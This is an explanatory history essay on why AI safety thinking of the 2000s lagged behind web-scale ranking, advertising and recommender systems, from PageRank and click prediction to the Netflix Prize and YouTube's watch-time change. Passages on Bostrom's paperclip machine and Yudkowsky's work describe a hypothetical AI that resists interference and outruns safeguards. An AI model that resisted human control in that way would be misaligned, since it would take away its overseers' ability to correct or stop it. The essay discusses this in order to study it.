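# Why safety thinking about web-scale statistical AI lagged behind the systems being built

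## What is meant by the lag

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In the 2000s, the people writing about it worked mostly apart from those building the most widely used learning systems of the time, which were behind web search, online advertising and product recommendations. Both kinds of work were under way in 2001. In January, Google announced that it was serving 70 million searches a day, about half of them on its own site, and licensing its search technology to more than 150 companies (Google 2001). By December, its web search covered more than 2 billion documents (Google 2001). In June, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a nonprofit less than a year old, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, some 280 pages on how to design a future machine mind that would improve itself and still treat people well. He described the work as "near-book-length"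 (Yudkowsky 2001). It was arguably the first long design study in AI safety. It is less clear that it was the first book on the subject, since Blay Whitby had published one on the legal, moral and ethical side of AI in 1996.

The lag is the delay of about fifteen years before more than a few safety researchers began to treat social media feeds and recommendation engines as examples of the problem they had been writing about.

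### The two groups

Google had 284 full-time employees at the end of 2001 and 1,907 by March 2004, according to its *Form S-1* (2004), the filing it made before selling shares to the public. Of the later total, 596 worked in research and development, presumably only some of them on ranking or ads. Google spent about $91 million on research and development in 2003, or 9.5 percent of its $962 million revenue. Yahoo, Amazon and others also employed engineers on similar problems, so the total across these companies was probably in the thousands.

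The safety writers were few. Their main institution was the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, and its first official mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the Institute's name for advanced AI that benefits people and does not harm them. "Self-improving" referred to what Yudkowsky called seed AI, a hypothetical program that becomes far more capable than its original version by rewriting its own design. The founders therefore meant to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. The Institute later turned to the dangers of advanced AI that other people might build.

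In 2001 the Institute had only one available expert on Friendliness, Yudkowsky himself. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outside donor's review of the Institute's tax filings, found that its research grants from 2002 to 2004 all went to Yudkowsky and that it ended 2004 with about $32,000. It later received more money, much of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Even so, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who interviewed the staff, noted four full-time employees and total expenses of around $500,000 a year (Karnofsky 2011). Google had spent about 180 times that amount on research and development in 2003.

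A few others wrote on related questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bill Hibbard published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, and Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources. The *Timeline of AI safety* also lists a separate "machine ethics" group, which held a symposium in 2005 and studied how to give machines moral rules. Altogether this was plausibly a few dozen people.

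The groups had some contact with each other. In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, a short drive from Google. By 2011 its staff were preparing papers for what Karnofsky's notes describe as Google's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and a friend of the community worked on an AGI team there. This contact was with the part of Google that shared the Institute's interest in general intelligence, and search and advertising do not come up. Karnofsky suggested that a group with real insight into AI should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed. They thought that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AGI might work against their mission.

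These numbers affect how the word "lag" should be interpreted. An organization with one researcher may have left a topic alone because it had nobody to work on it, so the gap in its work is weak evidence that it overlooked the topic.

### The vocabulary

A single text ad beside a page of search results is enough to illustrate most of the terms.

*Web-scale statistical AI* means systems that *learn from data* about the behaviour of millions of users in order to rank, recommend or price items. To decide which ad appears, for example, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as showing a florist's ad when the query contains "roses". A system that learns from data instead records which ads people clicked after which queries and adjusts its choices to fit, without anyone writing a rule about florists. A *recommender system* picks a few items for a user out of a very large number, such as the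 videos a site suggests watching next, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The boundary with older methods is blurry. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, computed a score for each page from the links that pointed to it, so it used statistics but did not learn from users.

Engineers need a number to improve, and for ads the obvious one is the *click-through rate* (CTR), the share of showings that end in a click. An ad that draws 20 clicks in 1,000 showings has a CTR of 2 percent. In *Form S-1*, Google told prospective shareholders that its technology removed ads that users did not find helpful. Elsewhere in the filing, it gave removing ads with low CTRs as an example of how it improved relevance. Google said it wanted helpful ads, and clicks served as a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Writing much later on a forum for effective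 altruists, Vendrov and Nixon observed that the operators of the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Twitter also optimized for things that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent.

A proxy can work in users' favour. Google's use of CTR to pull ads plausibly did, since the company warned investors that removing low-CTR ads might reduce its revenue in the short run. But *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize it hard. If clicks determine which ads survive, advertisers will learn to write ads that people click and then regret clicking.

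A *feedback loop* arises when a system's outputs change the behaviour that it later learns from. For example, an ad at the top of the page gets more clicks partly because of its position. The system then treats those clicks as evidence of the ad's quality and keeps it at the top.

The safety writers mostly had a different object in mind. A *utility maximizer* is an idealized agent with a fixed utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number U(s) to every possible outcome s. For each available action a, the agent works out the expected value

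Σ P(s | a) · U(s),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s given the action. It then takes whichever action scores highest. Bostrom's example from 2003 is a superintelligent machine with the single goal of making paperclips. It would turn the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it would resist anyone who tried to interfere, because interference means fewer paperclips.

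An ad ranker that always shows the ad with the highest predicted chance of a click also fits this formula, with U equal to 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Much of the later argument that web systems belong within AI safety depends on this similarity. But the ranker chooses from a short list of ads and does not plan, whereas the paperclip machine can consider any action and plan years ahead.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves or affects want. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits the values of whoever it is meant to be aligned with, which could be one person, an organization or all of humanity. That choice matters because a feed that keeps people scrolling past midnight may be well aligned with the company that runs it but badly aligned with the users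 it leaves tired the next morning. Hardly anyone used the word this way in the 2000s, so applying it to that decade is hindsight.

### What would count as a lag

Safety thinking counts as lagging here only if a risk was visible in systems already in use and people whose stated concern covered that risk took years to address it. An engineer who tuned ads in 2003 and never thought about human extinction was not lagging in this sense, and neither was a philosopher who had only ever promised to study superintelligence.

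Most of the difficulty lies in the stated concern. Yudkowsky restricted Friendly AI to systems advanced enough to be "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals", which search engines in 2001 were not doing. He explicitly considered commercial AI, judged that any particular commercial system was unlikely to threaten humanity "as of April 2001", and remarked that nobody would want a data-mining system arguing with the chief executive about layoffs. Read literally, the document leaves no lag to explain, because the Institute had considered ordinary commercial software and excluded it from its remit.

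The definition of alignment in Burden et al. leads to the opposite answer, since it applies to any AI system, including a feed that works against its users. But it dates from 2023, and it seems unfair to hold earlier writers to it. The disagreement may be better described as one about whether the early writers' subject was a mechanism or a scale of harm, since they were concerned with both. The mechanism was a system that pursues the objective it was given and thereby damages something its makers cared about but left out. Web systems optimized for clicks are a fair candidate for that, so someone who thinks the mechanism was the subject will see a lag. The scale of harm was the end of humanity, which ad ranking was never a candidate for causing, so someone who thinks the scale was the subject will see people sticking to their topic.

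The length of the lag also depends on which events mark its start and end. Google began charging for AdWords, its advertising program, purely by the click in early 2002. Machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and in May of that year MIRI added a machine learning agenda to its theoretical one, according to Open Philanthropy's write-up of the institute. These dates give a lag of fourteen years. That is too long if the risk only became visible some time after 2002, which is likely, since a pricing rule is not yet a harm. But if the lag ends only with safety research specifically on recommender systems, fourteen years is too short, because neither of the 2016 documents was mainly about those.

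The table sets Google's milestones beside the safety literature of the same years. The search volumes after 2001 come from Search Engine Land's *Google now handles at least 2 trillion searches per year*. The 2004 entry on the right, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), proposes that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

| Year | Web systems | AI safety |
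|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Google launches AdWords | Atkins, Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
| 2001 | Google serves 70 million searches a day | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2002 | AdWords moves to charging only for clicks | Hibbard, *Super-Intelligent Machines* |
| 2003 | Google's AdSense starts matching ads to the content of other companies' pages | Bostrom's paper with the paperclip example |
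| 2004 | 200 million searches a day | Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| 2008–09 | More than 1 billion searches a day (2009) | Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives"; Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (both 2008) |
| 2012–14 | 100 billion searches a month (2012) | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| 2016 | At least 2 trillion searches a year | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |

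One company cannot represent the whole web, and search is arguably the mildest case because people who search usually know what they want. A rising number of searches is also evidence of wider reach, but only weak evidence of danger.

Three things are in dispute: whether there was a lag, what caused it, and whether it did any harm. An answer to one does not settle the others. One can hold that safety writers overlooked web systems for a decade and that nothing was lost, either because the evidence of harm from those systems was weak or because a few dozen people could not have changed how Google and Facebook ranked things. One can also deny that anybody overlooked anything and still regret the outcome. If the stakes of Friendly AI were, as Yudkowsky wrote, "simply, the future of humanity", then it was reasonable to spend one salary on Friendly AI and leave ad ranking to others, though it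 might still have been better if someone had funded a second salary for work on ad ranking.

### "They studied symbolic AI"

It is only partly right to say that the lag arose because early safety writers studied symbolic AI while web systems used statistical methods. Symbolic AI means programs that reason with explicit facts and rules that people have typed in. Machine learning researchers sometimes call it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI.

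The claim that safety thinking lagged has some basis. In 2001, Yudkowsky advised developers to prefer "the declarative to the procedural", which means storing goals as explicit statements that the AI can inspect and revise. He thought that parts of his design could be added to any existing system that stored its goals this way. An ad ranker trained on clicks does not store its goals this way. Its objective is in the formula that its engineers used for training, and what it has learned is spread over a large set of numbers. Someone working on such a ranker would have found little in the advice to apply.

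But the same document calls classical AI "a dead end", and its proposed goal system used probabilities and treated the programmers' instructions as evidence about what the goals should be. Burden et al. connect the safety writing of the 2000s to decision theory and Bayesian statistics. They see this as consistent with AI research generally, which was also coming to model its systems as agents that maximize expected value. They add that Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without specifying how it would be built.

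People have also used the GOFAI label as a put-down, which is a reason to be wary of it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013. A safety researcher recalls in the memoir *Diary of a Doomer* that people in machine learning dismissed Russell as a GOFAI researcher as deep learning was taking over the field. Their reaction is better evidence about the rivalry between schools of AI than about what the people worried about safety had been studying.

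Broadly, early writers on AI safety studied goal-directed agents in the abstract, without specifying how they worked. This approach could in principle have covered a system trained on clicks, but it did not account for users whose habits change in response to what the system shows them, which is the source of much of the trouble with web systems.

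## How search, ads and recommendation became learning systems, 1998–2012

Two graduate students set by hand the ranking formula for the first version of Google. Over the next fourteen years, engineers at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Netflix and Yahoo built programs that adjusted themselves to what people clicked, bought, rated and watched.

### PageRank

In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype at Stanford that covered 24 million pages. Existing search engines relied heavily on matching keywords, with poor results. On one of the most popular, the top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day. PageRank, their score based on incoming links, gave more weight to links from pages that themselves scored highly:

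PR(A) = (1 − d) + d · [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links out of page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page therefore splits its score equally among the pages it links to.

Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then:

PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 · PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.15 + 0.85 · PR(A)/2

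PR(C) = 0.15 + 0.85 · [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

Each score depends on the others, so the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. If every page starts at 1, the first round gives A = 1, B = 0.575 and C = 1.425. The scores settle at about 1.16, 0.64 and 1.19. C scores highest because two pages link to it. A has only one incoming link, but that link carries C's whole score, so A scores nearly as high.

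Brin and Page justified the formula with a "random surfer" who clicks links at random, sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is then the chance of finding the surfer there. (They wrote that all the scores add up to one. With the formula as printed they add up to the number of pages, so in this example one has to divide by three, which gives 39, 21 and 40 percent.)

Google ranked pages partly by PageRank. It also counted where the search words appeared on a page, such as in the title or in large type, and gave each kind of appearance a weight. Brin and Page described finding the right weights as "something of a black art". To test a change to the ranking, they checked its effect on earlier searches whose results a trusted user had evaluated.

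PageRank used links as a proxy for a page's importance. This created a feedback loop, because people who made web pages and knew that links brought visitors had a reason to manufacture links. Brin and Page knew that companies already manipulated search engines for profit, but they optimistically thought a personalized PageRank could make this nearly impossible.

### The appendix on advertising

Brin and Page explained their distrust of advertising in an appendix titled "Advertising and Mixed Motives". When they searched their prototype for "cellular phone", the first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a company paid to show phone ads on its search engine would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

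In their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page worried most about bias that nobody would notice. One search company, OpenText, had reportedly sold the top places in its results, and it did not survive the uproar as a search engine. But a company could quietly add a small bonus for friendly firms' pages and probably get away with it. Brin and Page had also seen a major search engine fail to return an airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name, a query on which the airline happened to have bought an expensive ad. More generally, the better the results are, the fewer ads a user needs. They concluded that there should be a competitive search engine that was transparent and based in academia.

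Google started selling ads two years later. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) reposted the appendix, partly because of the growing number of ads in Google's results.

In the appendix, Brin and Page feared that the people who ran a search engine would deliberately bias its results. This is close to the later worry about misaligned objectives, but the appendix does not discuss a program that learns to bias results because doing so raises a metric it was built to raise.

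### The ad auction

A search engine could simply give the best ad position to the highest bidder. Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007), in *Predicting Clicks*, reported that Yahoo still did this but planned to join most of the other large search engines, which ranked ads by expected revenue. Advertisers paid only when someone clicked, so the expected revenue from showing an ad once was roughly

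score = bid × predicted CTR.

Say two florists want the top ad position for the query "roses". The first bids $2.00 a click and has a predicted click-through rate of 1 percent, for a score of $0.02. The second bids $0.50 and has a predicted click-through rate of 5 percent, so it wins with a score of $0.025.

In the usual design, the generalized second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to keep its position, not its full bid. The price per click is the next ad's score divided by the winner's CTR, here $0.02 / 0.05, or 40 cents. Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues (2010) gave a similar example, which they called over-simplified, in *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising*. A $1.00 bid with a 10 percent CTR beats a $2.00 bid with a 4 percent CTR. The winner pays 80 cents a click, while the runner-up pays $1.25 for a worse position.

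This pricing rule gives advertisers a strong reason to pursue clicks. If the winning florist rewrites its ad and its predicted CTR rises from 5 to 10 percent, its price per click falls from 40 cents to 20. The rule also makes prediction errors expensive for the search engine. If the engine predicts a CTR of 3 percent for the florist who bid $2.00, when the actual rate is 1 percent, that florist wins and pays 83 cents a click. The engine then earns about $8 from 1,000 showings in the top position, instead of the $20 it would have earned from the correct winner.

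### Learning to predict clicks

Click counts alone were a poor guide to an ad's click-through rate, because most ads got very few clicks. Richardson and colleagues calculated that an ad with a true rate of 5 percent had to be shown 1,000 times before one could be even 85 percent confident that the estimate was within one percentage point. Advertisers were also constantly adding new ads, which had no record at all.

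Richardson and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, predicted the CTR of new ads with logistic regression:

CTR = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z)), where Z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a fact about the ad expressed as a number, such as 1 if the title contains the word "official" and 0 if it does not. Each w is a weight that the program learns from past clicks, and the curve turns any total Z into a probability between 0 and 1. The data covered more than a million ads from 10,000 advertisers, and the model was tested on advertisers it had not been trained on.

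The baseline was to guess the average click-through rate (CTR) for every ad. Adding the CTRs of other ads for the same search term reduced the error by 13 percent, and adding those for related terms brought the reduction to 20 percent. The reduction reached 29.5 percent after adding data on the ad's text and web page, how narrowly the advertiser had targeted the ad, and how common the search term was.

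The researchers had written 81 features of an ad's quality by hand, such as excess exclamation marks and the advertiser's reputation, and had added a feature for each of the 10,000 most common words in the ads. To their surprise, removing the word features eliminated about three quarters of the improvement that came from ad quality. Words such as "official" and "latest" had high weights, while "trial" and "deals" had low ones. The researchers inferred that people preferred established companies to free offers, in which case clicks were plausibly a decent proxy for what users wanted. But they also wrote of ad quality "as measured by user clicks", which makes clicks a measure of quality by definition.

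They did correct for the feedback loop in which a top position brings an ad extra clicks. They separated the chance that someone sees an ad in a given position from the chance that someone who sees it clicks, and counted only the second as the ad's click-through rate.

Microsoft later held an internal competition to find a better predictor. The winner, adPredictor, took over in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in the summer of 2009. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010) explained in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* that adPredictor stored two numbers for each weight, a best guess and a measure of uncertainty about that guess. Each click or non-click updated both. The measure of uncertainty helps distinguish an ad with 3 clicks in 12 showings from one with 30 in 100. The first has the lower click-through rate so far, but it could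 easily turn out to be the better ad.

Graepel and colleagues described the feedback loop in which predictions determine which ads people see, and the program learns only from those ads. If the prediction for an ad is too low, the ad may never be shown, and the program may never correct the error. Their answer was exploration, which means sometimes showing ads that don't look best in order to learn about them. They also wrote that advertisers, users and the search engine had "different, even contradictory objectives", and that the standard accuracy measures were only a proxy for how well the predictor served the larger system.

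Google's account came three years later. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described a model with billions of weights that made many billions of predictions a day. It was still logistic regression. After each showing, the program changed the weight of every feature present in proportion to

y − p,

where p was the predicted probability of a click and y was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If the model predicted 5 percent and the user clicked, the relevant weights rose in proportion to 0.95. If the user did not click, they fell in proportion to 0.05. The engineers chose this single-layer model over a deep neural network, which allowed them to use more data. Much of their effort went into details. For example, letting each feature learn at its own speed cut one measure of error by 11.2 percent, when they considered 1 percent large.

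McMahan and colleagues also noted an "inherent feedback loop" in the system, which ruled out theoretical guarantees for their method of correcting biased predictions. Engineers at both companies knew about feedback loops and published on them, but they treated the loops as a threat to prediction accuracy and did not examine their effects on users.

McMahan and colleagues may have thought the auction already protected users' interests. In a talk on the same work, they said that search ads "align incentives", since the search engine gets paid only if the user clicks. Graepel (2010), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning in Computational Advertising*, likewise presented accurate click prediction as good for the user, the advertiser and the search engine. Brin and Page had expected nearly the opposite. Charging by the click discourages a search engine from showing ads that nobody wants, but it does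 not address clicks that people regret, or help the phone buyer who would have been better off reading the study about driving.

### Amazon's table of similar items

Amazon had stronger evidence than clicks, because it knew what people had paid for. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) described item-to-item collaborative filtering. Earlier recommenders looked for customers similar to you and suggested what those customers had bought. Amazon had 29 million customers, so this was too slow to do while a page loaded. It compared items instead and computed the comparisons in advance.

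For each item, the program lists the customers who bought it and everything else those customers bought. It then computes a similarity for each pair of items. One common measure, when the data simply record who bought what, is

similarity = (buyers of both) / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second).

Suppose 100 people bought a book about roses, 25 bought one about pruning, and 20 bought both. The similarity between the two books is 20 / √(100 × 25), or 0.4. A best-seller with 10,000 buyers might share 50 of them with the rose book, more than the pruning book does, but its similarity is only 0.05, so the program recommends the pruning book to someone who bought the rose book. When a customer arrives, the program only has to look up the items similar to those the customer has already bought or rated.

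Linden and colleagues wrote that click and purchase rates for Amazon's recommendations "vastly exceed" those of banner ads and best-seller lists. They gave no figures, and some customers would presumably have found the pruning book anyway, so it is hard to say how much Amazon gained. The method did spread, and in a 2017 retrospective quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, Smith and Linden wrote that it was in use across most of the web.

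Amazon used joint purchases as a proxy for interest. This creates a feedback loop, which the 2003 article does not discuss. When Amazon shows the pruning book to people who buy the rose book, more of them buy both, and the pair's similarity score rises in the next version of the table.

### The Netflix Prize

On 2 October 2006, Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Netflix (2006) gave contestants more than 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, by about 480,000 anonymous customers on nearly 18,000 titles. They had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix withheld. The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE):

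RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

A program that was always off by one star would have an RMSE of 1. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, so the target was 0.8572. Winning the prize meant reducing the typical error by slightly less than a tenth of a star.

Netflix randomly split the withheld ratings into two sets to discourage teams from tuning their entries to the answers. It published scores on the "quiz" set but withheld scores on the "test" set, which decided the prize. Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year. More than 50,000 people took part, according to Feuerverger (2012).

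One of the most successful techniques was matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. A simple version predicts

rating = μ + b(user) + b(film) + q · p,

where μ is the average of all ratings, the two b terms record whether this user is generous and this film popular, and q · p multiplies the user's numbers by the film's and adds up the results. Say μ is 3.6, the user rates 0.2 below average and the film gets 0.5 above. If the user's numbers are (0.8, −0.3) and the film's are (0.5, 1.0), the last term is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the prediction is 4.0 stars. Nobody tells the program what the numbers mean. It starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on known ratings, with a penalty on large values so that it does not just memorize the data. One number may end up tracking something like how violent a film is, but it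 need not correspond to anything a person could name.

Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, wrote that simple factor models easily beat neighbourhood methods, which include Amazon's method, on speed and accuracy. Neighbourhood methods were still worth including in a blend because they made different mistakes.

BellKor, which won the 2007 Netflix Progress Prize, said it had blended "107 individual results" to reach an RMSE of 0.8712, an improvement of 8.43 percent (quoted in Lathia, *Netflix*, 2007). People often attribute the number to the entry that won the overall competition and describe it as 107 methods, but one algorithm run with different settings can produce several results. Most of the results added little. BellKor's report, excerpted in Algorithms Analyzed's *BellKor algorithm overview* (2008), gives an 8 percent improvement for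 a blend of 11 results, and the team believed that far fewer than 107 were necessary.

The 2008 Progress Prize went to the teams BellKor and BigChaos for an improvement of 9.44 percent (KDnuggets, *Netflix Progress Prize 2008 awarded to team BellKor in BigChaos*, 2008). A third team, Pragmatic Theory, then joined them, and together they submitted the winning entry on 26 July 2009. Its test RMSE of 0.8567 was about 10.1 percent better than Cinematch's. The final blend combined more than 107 results. Töscher and colleagues listed 101 from only one of their training procedures, and Koren (2009) wrote in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that the final solution also included all the predictors from BellKor's 2008 report. Töscher and colleagues trained each new model to improve the blend, even when this made the model itself less accurate.

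Linden (2007), in *BellKor ensemble for recommendations*, congratulated that year's winners but felt "a little queasy" about a method that was hard to explain and likely to overfit, doing well on the contest data but worse elsewhere.

The Netflix Prize used accuracy on past ratings as a proxy for Netflix's stated aim of connecting people with films they love. The two are related, but a person might admire a film, give it five stars and never be in the mood for another like it. The contest also had no feedback loop, because all the ratings dated from 2005 or earlier and contestants' predictions could not affect what anybody watched. Thousands of people therefore learned to build recommenders without having to account for how users react to recommendations.

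### Yahoo's news bandit

The loop was harder to ignore in news, where stories go stale within hours, leaving little time to collect data. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studied how to choose the featured story on Yahoo's front page from a small pool that human editors had picked.

A bandit problem is named after a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. The problem is contextual if some information is available before each choice, such as the user's age and reading history. In *Exploration for Evaluation and Optimization*, a talk by one of the 2010 paper's co-authors, Langford (2017) described the general cycle: a user arrives, the company chooses what to show,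 and the user reacts. The company never finds out how the user would have reacted to something else.

The Yahoo algorithm, LinUCB, predicts the chance of a click on each story for this user, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and shows the story with the highest total:

score = predicted CTR + α × (standard error of the prediction)

Microsoft's two ads can serve as stories. The one with 3 clicks in 12 showings has an estimated click rate of 25 percent, with a standard error of about 12.5 points. The one with 30 clicks in 100 showings has an estimate of 30 percent and a standard error of 4.6 points. If α is 1 and we ignore differences between users, each score is the estimate plus one standard error. The scores are then 37.5 and 34.6, so the algorithm shows the less-tested story. If that story is still at 25 percent after 100 showings, its score will have fallen to about 29 and the algorithm will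 drop it.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on more than 33 million recorded events. Yahoo had chosen the stories in these records at random, so the researchers could keep only the cases in which their algorithm would have made the same choice. LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored information about the user, and its advantage was greater when data were scarce.

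The proxy was again clicks. Exploration addresses the part of the feedback loop that arises because the program has little data on stories it has rarely shown. It doesn't address the other part, in which a reader's tastes may change after months of seeing whatever gets clicked. A bandit algorithm treats each visit as a separate round, and only later recommenders that used reinforcement learning tried to plan over a series of visits.

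### Data, theory and the name "AI"

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira offered a general explanation for such successes in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that human language and behaviour probably have no short, elegant equations like those of physics, so researchers should stop looking for them and use the data. Speech recognition and machine translation had done well because people already produced huge quantities of transcripts and translations for their own purposes. Other language tasks lagged because someone had to label the examples by hand. Simple models with enough data also tended to beat elaborate models with less. In 2006, Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a collection large enough to more than make up for its many errors.

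The ad systems fit this argument well. At Microsoft, using 10,000 ordinary words as features helped more than most of the features experts had devised, and Google ran a simple model at an enormous scale. The Netflix Prize fits less well, since every team had the same ratings and the gains came from better and more varied models. The argument also has a limit that matters more for safety, which is that behavioural data record what people did, and collecting a hundred times as many clicks does not show which ones people regretted.

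The people who built these systems mostly used narrower names than AI. Brin and Page listed "Information Retrieval" among their keywords, and Linden and colleagues called Amazon's recommendations targeted marketing. Netflix invited people who knew about "machine learning and recommendation systems", Graepel and colleagues presented adPredictor at a machine learning conference, and McMahan and colleagues also wrote of machine learning. Li and colleagues wrote about bandits. Richardson and colleagues filed their paper under "Artificial Intelligence", in the subcategory "Learning", but they were choosing from a standard list that put machine learning there. Halevy and his co-authors came closest to the AI label. They published in a magazine devoted to AI, and one of them, Norvig, had written a textbook on the subject with Stuart Russell.

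Someone looking for "AI" in the 2000s could therefore have missed most of these systems. Specialists have a weaker excuse, because they knew that machine learning was a branch of AI.

### From views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions mainly favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted as a view even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggestions to favour watch time, and it made a similar change to its search results later that year. A Bing experiment showed that metrics other than clicks could have the same kind of flaw and reward bad search results.

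Roughly, the new objective was

expected watch time = chance of a click × average time watched after a click.

A video with a lurid thumbnail might get clicks from 10 percent of the people shown it, who then watch for 30 seconds on average. Another might get clicks from 4 percent, who watch for five minutes. The first averages 3 seconds of watch time per showing and the second 12, so ranking by clicks favours the first, while ranking by watch time favours the second. Ranking by watch time works like the ad auction, with minutes watched in place of the bid.

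YouTube knew that the change would reduce views, its most visible statistic. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20 percent. Since YouTube accepted this drop, it was presumably not just maximizing whatever number it had, and the new proxy was probably better for viewers than the old one. YouTube told video makers that the change was about engagement and discovery, and did not mention AI.

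Watch time had its own weaknesses. It counted an hour that someone enjoyed the same as an hour they had meant to spend asleep. It also created a new feedback loop through video creators. They had learned to write misleading titles when YouTube rewarded clicks, and now they had a reason to make their videos longer.

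## What early AI safety writers worried about, 2000–2008

In these years, safety writers worried about a kind of AI that nobody had built, one that could make plans, improve its own design and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both explicitly excluded existing commercial software from their discussions. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in 2003 that the danger would come from AI that corporations ran for profit, and Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about something else.

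### Self-improvement and the commercial exemption

*Creating Friendly AI* covers only systems that make real-world plans. Yudkowsky thought such systems might pass human level very quickly because they could rewrite their own code, their owners could add hardware, and transistors are much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or holding a false belief, since such a measure might work well at first but would fail once the AI outgrew it. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold the AI back by force.

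*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traced the idea of runaway improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would then spot further improvements, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

In the draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists completed in a Chicago squash court in 1942. A reactor keeps going only if each fission triggers at least one more on average. Suppose that each self-improvement likewise leads to k further ones. The total that follows from a single improvement, counting the first, is

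1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.9994, the lower of Yudkowsky's two figures, that is about 1,700 improvements, after which progress stops. With k = 1.0006, the sum has no limit. A program could therefore improve modestly for years and then run away after a very small change.

The ad systems were far below this threshold. Microsoft's adPredictor adjusted its weights after every click, but better weights did not help it design a better predictor, so its engineers had to do that.

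In a section on commercial AI, Yudkowsky wrote that the amount of Friendliness a commercial system needed depended on its ability to improve itself, its current intelligence, its expected future intelligence and its computing power. He did not list how many people use the system or how much they rely on it. An ad auction would have scored high only on computing power. He called data-mining systems "tool-level AIs" and accepted that a company might not want one to have a very cautious morality.

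Yudkowsky had more advice for companies that thought their project might eventually exceed human intelligence. He advised them to build each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary, and to teach the AI the 10 percent of Friendliness content that provided 90 percent of the benefit. The Institute itself aimed for as much Friendliness as a mind of a given level could use. Yudkowsky hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would advise other AI projects and sign their confidentiality agreements. He couldn't sign any himself, because he expected to lead the Institute's own attempt to build an AI. The Institute therefore did intend to work with industry, but mainly with companies trying to build minds.

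He included ordinary commercial AI because, as he put it, "commercial AIs aren't getting any stupider". The main goal was what he called forwards compatibility, meaning that programmers should design current systems so that they could make later versions safe. On this view, a commercial product mattered because of what it might become, and its present effect on customers was left to others.

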